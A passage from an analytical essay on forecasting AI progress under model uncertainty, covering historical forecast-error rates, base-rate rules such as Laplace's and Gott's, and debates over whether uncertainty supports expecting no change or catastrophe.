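2. Suppose the true standard deviation was t times the stated one, where t differs from forecast to forecast but is never below 1. If t is 1, the chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations is 5%. If t is 2, the chance is 32%, and if t is 4, it is 62%.
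3. Give t a distribution that is highest at 1 and falls away like the right half of a bell curve, in proportion to exp(−(t − 1)²/2u²). The parameter u sets how quickly it falls, so a larger u means more overconfidence. Averaging the chances from step 2 over this distribution gives the widened forecast.
4. Choose the u that best fits the past errors. Shlyakhter found that u is about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections.

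At u = 3, half of all forecasts have a true standard deviation more than three times the stated one. The table gives the chance that the outcome differs from the forecast, in either direction, by more than a given number of stated standard deviations.

| Distance from the forecast | Normal distribution | Widened, u = 1 | Widened, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 32% | 55% | 70% |
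| More than 2 | 5% | 25% | 47% |
| More than 3 | 0.3% | about 10% | 32% |

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI milestone in ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. Under a normal distribution, the chance that it arrives before year 4 or after year 16 is 0.3%. If AI forecasters are as overconfident as energy forecasters were, the chance is 32%, split evenly between early and late. The wider distribution also wrongly puts about 8% on dates that have already passed. Shlyakhter recommends cutting off the tails where outside knowledge sets a clear limit, and rescaling the rest.

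The value of 3 may be too low, because Shlyakhter left out the worst errors. Shlyakhter excluded 144 of the 544 energy projections because their errors were more than 100 times the stated standard deviation, which uncertainty about the model's parameters could not explain. These are the cases that matter for out-of-model error, although some of the ratios may be so large only because the low and high estimates nearly coincided. Counting them as surprises would cut the share of outcomes within one standard deviation from about 30% to 22%. Shlyakhter also excluded 31 of the 164 countries, partly because of unexpected migration.

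The energy projections, however, were conditional on stated assumptions. Sherwin et al. (2018), who studied the same series, note that its stated goal is to project how the energy system would develop under existing policies and without major technological breakthroughs. Some of the errors therefore come from omissions that the forecasters announced in advance, much like the AI Futures Project's exclusion of government slowdowns. Someone who bases decisions on such a projection still needs to allow for those omissions.

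Forecasts that extend a trend can fail badly too. Berkeley Lab describes a study that assumed US energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. The study forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but the actual figure was 105. We can't estimate a failure rate from one case chosen because the forecast was wrong, but it shows that exponential growth can fail to continue even after twenty steady years.

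### Forecasts that can and cannot be checked

A record of past errors is most useful when the next forecast resembles the earlier ones. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls a task "weather-like" if forecasters use the same model hundreds of times and see the results, as they do when predicting tomorrow's temperature. It calls a task "climate-like" if the outcome arrives long after the model has gone out of use, or if the question comes up only once, such as how the euro would be affected if Greece left the currency.

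A model that succeeds at the first kind of task will not necessarily succeed at the second. A weather model that does well a few days ahead can be run for a whole year, but its forecast for a date next year is less informative than the historical temperatures for that date. One reason is that small errors in a model's equations can grow over time into large errors in its output. As with a Monte Carlo simulation, extra runs from slightly different starting points do not help. Adding detail may not help either, and Thompson and Smith warn that it can make forecasts worse.

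Anyone who extrapolates METR's time horizons can check the result against new AI models every few months. But the full automation of AI research will happen at most once, and forecasters keep replacing the models they use to predict it. The AI Futures Project published two timelines models in 2025 alone. A good record of predicting time horizons a quarter ahead is evidence about the trend, but only weak evidence about what happens when AI takes over the research that drives the trend.

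For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith see no alternative to expert judgment about how far to trust the model. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The IPCC took the range that contained 90% of climate model results for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Reporting a 90% chance would also have been a judgment that the models' structure was perfect.

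These numbers don't determine the model weight, w. If an inadequate model's range never contained the truth, a drop from 90% to 67% would imply a w of 0.74. If its range would still contain the truth half the time by luck, the same drop implies a w of only 0.42. A surprise rate is enough to show how far to widen a forecast, but estimating w also requires knowing how often a faulty model's range would still contain the truth.

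### Skill over five years or more

People have made many long-range forecasts, but few can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no range or probability, so we can't tell whether it counts as a success.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last questions resolved in 2022. They used the Brier score,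 which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

| Question and horizon | Share of cases with a change | Score for always forecasting no change | Average score of all forecasters | Average score of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
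| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with time, but at 25 years the forecasters still did better than someone who always predicted no change or someone who knew in advance how often changes would occur but not where. The experts had given countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years an average probability of 72% of doing so, compared with 9% for countries that did not. For border changes, expertise made no difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast.

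This evidence is encouraging but thin. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance, and they say the questions were easy and the period placid. They calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out, the nuclear experts would have scored worse than the others on that question, because they had thought war less likely. Forecasting AI is harder, because AI changes fast and its most important changes have no precedent.

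The forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthened. A steady risk of 10% per five years compounds to 41% over 25 years, but most forecasters who started at 10% or more ended up below what compounding implies. Someone who estimates the chance that an AI forecasting model breaks down within two years and then extends that estimate to twenty could easily make the same mistake.

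*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested statistical models at horizons of 10 and 25 years. It found several reasonably well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges about as often as they should. For variables that drift without returning to an average, a simple random walk was enough. This model treats each change as random, so its range keeps widening with time. Good calibration at 25 years is possible, but it may require ranges too wide to rule out much.

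### Where AI forecasters may fall short

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its forecasting test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The questions that have resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but a test that is only a few years old can't have scored ten-year forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) adds that AI forecasters were clearly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year ago, and that experts still rate them below top human forecasters on such questions, which include many about AI policy.

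*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes a more specific weakness. The researchers gave AI models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of forecasts. Some of the series came from simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts for these epidemics. The rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, where +1 would mean that a more capable model always did better. When growth was linear, with the same kind of sudden fall, the correlation was +0.61.

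The same reversal appeared in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The researchers had selected their house price and hyperinflation data for crashes, but had not selected the measles seasons this way. More capable models detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, but left the bottom roughly where it was. When growth stopped, the top of the range was far too high. Scores based on a single yes-or-no threshold did not reveal the problem.

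Knowing that a trend might break was not enough to prevent the error. One model, forecasting prices in Brazil from 1985 to 1989, mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but gave that possibility almost no weight. It followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. These experiments are from May 2026, mostly with the models' reasoning set to a minimum, and current systems may do better. Only one test, a simulated strategy game, was repeated with normal reasoning, and the effect became stronger.

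AI progress follows the same pattern of rapid growth that something might interrupt, so long-range AI forecasts deserve particular care. But that is no reason to assume they will be too high, because almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies has recently underestimated AI progress, as Todd (2026) documents in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### What carries over to AI

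None of these failure rates can be used to predict the direction of the next error. Shlyakhter found that the energy forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. A forecaster who uses these rates has a reason to widen the range of a forecast, but needs a separate argument to move it earlier or later.

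Borrowing a value of u from another field is a guess. Shlyakhter had no past forecasts of sea level to score, so he used the value from physics, u = 1, as a lower estimate. That raised the chance of a rise of more than 150 centimetres by 2050 from about five in a million to 1.8%. The choice of u determined most of the answer, even though it came from data on particles and nuclei, which contain no information about ice sheets. For AI, the value from energy and population forecasts, u = 3, seems a more natural starting point, because energy use and population depend on policy and human decisions, as AI progress does. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly shape how AI develops, and that people who forecast AI have done worse on those subjects than on the technology.

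It will take a long time for AI forecasts to build a record that can replace these borrowed figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025 it could score only 38 near-term questions, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Extrapolations of METR's trend also share their data, so a dozen of them count as closer to one case than to twelve.

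Even ten independent cases would leave the failure rate very uncertain. If four of ten comparable models had failed, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 74%, so w could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.88. With a model output of 80% and a fallback of 20%, the combined forecast could then be anywhere from 36% to 73%.

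## Why does doubt about a model not support a forecast of no change?

People who distrust forecasts of rapid AI progress often conclude that not much will happen. This habit, the default of no change, rests on an inference with three steps:

1. Models of AI progress leave out many things that could matter.
2. So nobody should trust their forecasts.
3. So we should expect things to stay roughly as they are.

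Step 1 is true, and step 2 is often reasonable for long-range forecasts, but step 3 doesn't follow. Distrusting a model only shifts weight from its forecast to the fallback. That supports a forecast of no change only if the fallback probability of change is close to zero, and steps 1 and 2 give no reason to think it is.

If a model's output is 80% and the forecaster gives the model a weight of 70%, the forecast is 56% even with a fallback of zero. To get below 5%, the forecaster would also have to cut the weight to about 6% or less.

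"No change" is also a model, with its own omissions. A forecast that the invented AI will still be limited to one-hour tasks in five years either leaves out everything driving the trend, such as research and investment in chips, or assumes that something will offset it all. Even the war in the earlier example delayed the 1,000-hour milestone by only three years. For the AI to remain limited to one-hour tasks, a disruption would have to stop progress completely, starting today.

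### Three meanings of "no change"

"No change" can mean that AI's capability stays at its present level, that the present rate of progress continues, or that nothing dramatic happens to society. When capability is already rising, the first two contradict each other. The table shows both for the invented AI. It splits the constant rate into two versions because the AI's task length rose from half an hour to one hour in the past six months, which could count as a gain of half an hour or as one doubling.

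| What stays the same | Task length in five years |
|---|---|
| The level | 1 hour |
| The gain of half an hour every six months | 6 hours |
| The doubling time of six months | 1,024 hours |

All three rows describe things carrying on as before, yet the last figure is about a thousand times the first. The claim that "things usually continue as they are" is not yet a forecast about AI, because it fits all three rows.

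Society could also stay much the same while AI improves, for example if companies adopt it slowly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that some sceptics about AI risk hold a view like this. In 2023, 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), spent eight weeks debating 11 people who were worried about AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

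The sceptics' position is coherent, but doubt about models of AI capability can't support it, because they accepted that AI would become extremely capable. They need evidence that people would keep control for centuries after that.

Climate forecasters have had a similar dispute. *Global Warming Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) argued that experts' predictions are not useful in complex and uncertain situations, and that claims of future warming therefore deserve no more credence than claims of cooling. *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (Gavin, 2007) replied that the IPCC's projections had already done better than a forecast of no change.

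In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) gave a better reason for using no change as a benchmark. They claimed that temperature varies irregularly on all relevant timescales and that the changes of the late 1900s were not unusual. If a quantity does vary that way, its present value is a sensible central forecast. Even then, the forecast range for a random walk is five times as wide after 25 years as after one. But METR's time horizons have risen steeply for years, so the natural benchmark for AI capability is a continuation of that trend.

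### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known argument from uncertainty in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), answering people who think AI poses an existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Cowen still predicts radical technological change, writing that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without it, that AI is about to bring it, and that hardly anyone is ready.

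Cowen notes that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring. People can predict short-term effects imperfectly, but he says nobody is good at predicting even the medium term. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely. On this view, existential risk from AI is a distant possibility like every other imagined future, so it should not impress anyone very much.

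Cowen also explains why people who think about AI risk for a long time tend to become pessimistic. Destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society would adapt to a new technology and hold together. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore keep finding ways for it to go wrong and come to feel that they can see what is coming, which Cowen calls "an illusion of predictability". This seems to me the strongest part of the post, because it would hold even if AI were dangerous. If hours of argument reliably produce pessimism whatever the truth is, that pessimism is weak evidence of danger.

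Rosenberg and colleagues' debates are a rough test of whether long argument makes people more pessimistic about AI, and neither group became much more pessimistic. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. But these people were arguing with opponents, and the worried group had formed its views before the project began, so we can't tell from the study how a newcomer's views would change if they reasoned alone.

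Cowen's agnosticism is harder to defend. One reply to sceptics of forecasting in general, described by Tetlock and colleagues, is that giving zero weight to forecasters with good records implies certainty that an abrupt break has made the past useless as a guide. Cowen could answer that AI is such a break, but that is already a substantial claim about what AI will do. He also expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast that, on his own view, nobody can make.

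In the post, Cowen concludes that society should "take the plunge". Cowen argues that upheaval is coming anyway, so we cannot stay as we are, and that AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks. Someone could accept this argument about the best policy and still think the risk is high. On climate, Cowen has drawn a more cautious lesson from uncertainty. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog that disagrees with the passage, quotes Cowen as writing that people who trust climate models less should worry more about extreme outcomes, and should not assume "that uncertainty is the friend of inaction".

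### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who also wrote *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, so he agreed that humanity would probably survive, but he objected to the reasoning. He tried three ways of turning it into a valid argument and rejected each.

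Alexander disputes the argument that, because hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, we should assume AI won't either unless we have strong evidence. He imagines an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but with no record of earlier starships to take a base rate from, nobody would conclude that it is harmless. For AI, the base rate depends on which past cases we count. It is near 0% if we count about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone. It is near 100% if we count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor and suppose, as Alexander does, that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time.

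Both counts are weak evidence. Fossils rarely show why an early human species disappeared. The record of inventions has the same flaw as the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, since nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone. Alexander shows that choosing a base rate takes an argument, which Cowen had not given, but he does not show that base rates are useless.

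On another reading, the argument is that AI could lead to a hundred different outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is about 1%. Alexander points out that this assumes the outcomes are equally likely and equally specific. In his example of an alien ship, the aliens might want to study us, trade for uranium or convert us to their religion. Someone could invent another hundred harmless possibilities and halve the estimated risk without learning anything about the ship.

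There is a further problem, which is that many unlikely scenarios can share an outcome. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and 40 of them end in disaster, each has a probability of 1% but disaster has a probability of 40%. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, reports a real example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters divided the possibilities for AI by 2050 into five:

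| Outcome by 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls, and AI matters about as much as nuclear power | 10% |
| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, mostly good | 30% |
| Change on that scale, mostly bad | 30% |
| AI improves itself beyond human control and is benevolent | 18% |
| AI improves itself beyond human control and causes human extinction | 12% |

These forecasters gave no outcome more than 30%, so they were very unsure what would happen. They still gave the two bad outcomes a combined 42%, and the outcome closest to no change only 10%. Zucker notes that the site's users may have a distorted view of AI, and that a forecaster can't collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. The numbers may well be wrong, but they show that someone can be unsure which change will come and still be fairly sure that some change will.

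The last reading is that the burden of proof lies with people who think AI is dangerous, so if nobody can prove the danger, we should treat it as zero. Cowen has said something milder in public. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people who fear that AI will destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case, and are too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk. It is reasonable to demand a convincing case before governments restrict something, but the lack of one does not settle how probable the danger is, just as an acquittal for lack of proof does not show that the defendant is innocent.

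Alexander's example is the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", because each side can claim that its view is the default and that the other has to prove its case.

Zucker contrasts two pieces of early Covid-19 coverage from the news site Vox. On 31 January 2020, Vox asked on Twitter whether the outbreak would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No". A week later, its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that too little was known to reassure anyone, and that deaths could reach the tens of thousands. Millions eventually died, so even Piper's bad case was far too low. Even so, her article, unlike the tweet, gave readers a reason to prepare.

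### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander ends by proposing that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another number needs a specific reason.

Giving the nonsense sentence a probability of 50% is sensible, because we have no more reason to believe it than to believe its opposite. But the rule gives inconsistent answers when a question can be divided in more than one way. If a bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, mimsy or slithy, giving each statement 50% makes the total 150%. An even split gives each a third, so the probability that bloxors are greeblic falls from 50% to a third only because the list has more options. Alexander found this mistake in the argument from a hundred outcomes.

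The same thing happens with dates. A person following the rule says 50% when asked only whether AI will fully automate coding by 2030. The same person says 25% when the 2030 date is one of four options: "by 2030", "in the 2030s", "in the 2040s" and "later or never".

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, suspects that the choice of which possibilities to list influenced the probabilities in the research behind AI 2027. That research estimated how long it would take to get from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher if humans did all the work. It listed four possibilities of 0, 2, 5 and 5 years, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, for an average of 3.5 years. Lunt finds these probabilities suspiciously close to 25% each. Lunt can't show that the list influenced them, but equal weights would have given an average of 3 years with these four cases and 2.3 years with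 the two five-year cases merged into one.

Alexander is still right to demand a specific reason, as long as the demand also applies to a probability of 50%. Real questions about AI use words that people understand, and forecasters know something about the answers. They have to use that knowledge to choose a probability, since they can't derive one from ignorance alone.

### When expecting no change works

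Expecting no change is often a good rule, because tomorrow usually resembles today and a tech company's announcement usually doesn't change everything. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander imagines a futurist who dismisses every predicted upheaval and ends up with the best record of all. Zucker agrees that continuity is a reasonable default "for most questions on most days".

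Alexander complains that such a futurist adds no information and could be replaced by a rock with "nothing ever changes" carved on it. They can also make other people overconfident. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that something won't happen, and several experts say they have looked into it and agree. You might move to 99.999%. If the experts were only applying the rule that nothing ever changes, you should have stayed at 99.9%, for the same reason that ten AI models with a shared assumption are hardly better than one.

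The rule also gets less reliable over longer periods. Alexander describes an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts raise some false alarms and lose their jobs, while advisers who always say it won't erupt have a 95% chance of a perfect record over 50 years. Over 500 years, however, the chance of at least one eruption is 39%.

The nuclear proliferation forecasts in Tetlock's study followed this pattern. Always predicting no change did as well as the experts at five years, but had more than twice their error at 25. The gap is larger on the study's other measure, the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so the study treated every 0% as 1%. With that adjustment, always predicting no change would have scored about 0.56 at 25 years,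 compared with 0.17 for the experts, where lower is better. The questions were about things that change slowly, which also favoured predicting no change.

Zucker cites Tetlock's better-known study of 284 experts, whose 82,000 predictions were less accurate than those of simple statistical models. Those models extrapolated recent trends, and extrapolating the recent trend in AI means forecasting much more progress. The study therefore doesn't support a forecast of no change, although people sometimes take it that way.

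### Arguing for slow progress

Forecasting slow progress is not a fallacy if the forecaster gives evidence for it. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most AI researchers and coders. Lunt also expected people to broadly accept that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reached a plateau. Lunt still forecast some change, expecting AI to work for much longer without supervision and to beat many video games it had never played.

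The main argument is a theory about how LLMs work. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which includes recall, arithmetic and other step-by-step processing, from deep thinking, the unconscious search for new connections that leads to a clever joke or a scientific idea. Lunt argues that LLMs have become much better at shallow thinking but that their design makes them bad at deep thinking. GPT-3, for example, produces each piece of text by passing information through 96 layers in one direction, which limits how many steps it can take before it starts again for the next piece.

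Lunt claims that everything the model was working on disappears at that point, except the text. This is too strong, because LLMs can look up stored results from their processing of earlier text. But in the standard design, they can't feed the output of a late layer back into an earlier one except by writing text.

Right or wrong, the theory is the kind of argument that a forecast of slow progress needs, because it gives a cause and its predictions can be checked. So far the evidence is against it. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in late 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau or with no meaningful self-improvement.

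Lunt also argues that AI 2027's numbers are guesswork. The step from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher might take no time at all or millennia, and Lunt doesn't believe anyone knows. Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork but were still among the best available. Even if Lunt is right, guesswork in an early forecast is not evidence for a late one. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Lifland, asked for a date for the Superhuman Coder, Lunt said 2050 and called the answer "essentially worthless". Lunt's confidence about 2027 depends on the theory of LLMs.

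Lifland and Lunt also disagreed less than it seemed. Lifland agreed with most of Lunt's predictions as a median case, and said that AI 2027 had been roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed.

### Inferring catastrophe from uncertainty

Someone who argues that "nobody understands these systems, so they will probably kill us" assumes a high fallback probability of disaster, just as someone who defaults to a forecast of no change assumes a low one. Uncertainty alone supports neither assumption.

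Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* offers a partial defence of confident pessimists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI smarter than humans. In Langosco's example, Alice gives a high probability of disaster because nobody knows how to control such an AI and every plausible scenario she can think of ends with AI taking over. Bob answers that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her probability should be much lower. Langosco thinks that they may agree about how uncertain the future is, and that they disagree about what happens by default when people don't understand what they are doing.

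A modern plane usually crashes only when several things fail at once. If a crash requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a crash is 0.1%. New software, however, can fail because of a single bug. If a program has five places where a fatal bug might be, each with an independent 50% chance of containing one, it has only about a 3% chance of working. Not knowing which bugs are there gives the programmer no reason to expect the program to run. If AGI resembles new software more than aviation, uncertainty about it should not be reassuring.

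Langosco accepts that doubt about a model should lower a very high probability, and gives the example of a pessimist whose model puts the chance of disaster at 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong, but most surprises would make things worse, since it is a bad sign when safety researchers misunderstand the system they are trying to make safe. Helpful surprises, such as regulation that delays AGI by ten years or unexpected progress in understanding how AI systems work, might together have a 10% chance of preventing disaster, so the final probability of disaster is about 90%.

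The mixture formula shows how much this depends on the fallback. With a model weight of 0.7, lowering the forecast from 99% to 90% requires a fallback of 69%. If "almost certainly wrong" means a model weight of 0.1, the fallback has to be 89%, and nearly all of the pessimism comes from the claim that surprises are mostly bad.

Langosco also argues that a 90% extinction risk is not much harder to justify than a 10% risk, because the normal extinction risk from a new technology is close to zero and even 10% is far above that. Whether this holds depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.1%, evidence has to multiply the odds by 111 to reach 10% and by another 81 to reach 90%, so the second step takes nearly as much evidence as the first. If the baseline is one in a million, evidence has to multiply the odds by about 111,000 to reach 10%, and the further factor of 81 is small by comparison.

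One commenter objected that failure by default is itself a model, and one that sceptics dispute. Langosco agreed that it needs supporting arguments and said that the post did not try to give them. Another commenter compared AGI to a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. In this comparison, sceptics doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode, rather than claiming that the bomb would be easy to defuse. Either surprise would be good news, so a pessimist who expects most surprises to be bad needs separate evidence that AGI is feasible, that someone will build it and that it would be hard to control.

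## What should a forecaster expect if the model is wrong?

The mixture formula needs a fallback distribution as well as a model weight. If a forecaster uses "nothing much will happen" as the fallback only because nobody knows what will happen, they commit the safe uncertainty fallacy again.

A forecaster whose detailed model has failed can start with a few simple rules, because they use little except how long something has gone on. Their weakness is that they leave out much of what people know about AI.

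### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also gives a probability for something that has never happened. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had tried to build AGI for 70 years without success.

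The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, it assumes that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The forecast follows in three steps:

1. For a given p, the chance that n years in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). So the chance of 70 failures in a row is 1/71, and the chance of 75 is 1/76.
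3. Seventy failures have already happened. The chance that the next five years fail too is therefore 1/76 divided by 1/71, which is 71/76, or 93.4%.

That leaves a 6.6% chance of AGI within five years. For ten years the chance of continued failure is 71/81, which leaves 12.3%.

The answer depends slightly on the unit of time. If a trial is a decade, there have been seven failures, and the chance of success in the next decade is 1/9, or 11.1%. The difference is larger when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance, or 67%, of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit: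 if something hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI, this gives a 6.7% chance of success within five years and 12.5% within ten.

### Gott's rule

The same formula, written as T/(T + t), is Gott's rule, named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how long humanity will last. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life, when it is T years old. The fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least t more years only if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t), which has a probability of T/(T + t). When t equals T, this gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

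Gott's rule applies equally well to trends. The data in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) go back to 2019, so the exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do has lasted about seven years. The rule gives it a 7/10.5, or 67%, chance of lasting another 3.5 years. The table applies the rule to three things that could each last another five years.

| What has lasted | How long so far | Chance of lasting five more years |
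|---|---|---|
| The absence of AGI | 70 years | 93% |
| Exponential growth in task length | 7 years | 58% |
| The faster growth since 2024 | about 3 years | 38% |

The first row suggests that AGI will probably not arrive soon, and the second that rapid progress will probably continue. Both can be right only if rapid progress seldom leads to AGI. If the trend has a 58% chance of lasting five years and AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving in that time, AGI can arrive in at most 11% of the cases where the trend lasts. Someone who thinks that five more years of this growth would probably produce AGI has to reject one of the two numbers.

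A trend can also end by speeding up. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR cautions that these figures depend somewhat on its choice of tasks. But if the recent ones are about right, the seven-year trend has already given way to faster growth. Over 3.5 years, doubling every 196 days multiplies task length by about 90, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 20,000.

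### When does age predict survival?

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. His standard prediction gives something a 95% chance of lasting for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks such tests prove very little. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) points out that about half the members of any large group chosen without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but a particular member whose age we know doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of living as long again. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Gott would win if the dog lived to twice its current age, with two-to-one odds in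 his favour, but he declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

The rule failed for the dogs because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. Caves concludes that the rule is a sensible guide only when we can't identify any time scale that matters, and that current information about a thing usually predicts its future better than its age does.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a more favourable account of why age can predict survival. Suppose something has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. The longer it lasts, the more evidence we have that the chance is small, and so the longer we should expect it to continue, even though it has not become any sturdier. With a uniform prior over that chance, the result approaches Gott's rule. Similarly, seven years of exponential growth in AI are evidence that the trend was never very fragile, though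 they don't make it any stronger.

Ord also shows that the effect persists if the chance of ending grows steadily, or even as a high power of time, but disappears if the chance grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. The chance of ending could grow this way for trends that depend on exponentially growing inputs. Davidson notes that spending on the largest AI training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in ten years by one costing $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

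So at least one cause of the trend has an identifiable time scale, because spending can't keep growing at that pace for another decade. Gott's rule gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting that long, but the calculation leaves out this limit on spending. The trend could still continue if better algorithms, or AI's own contribution to research, made up for slower growth in spending.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

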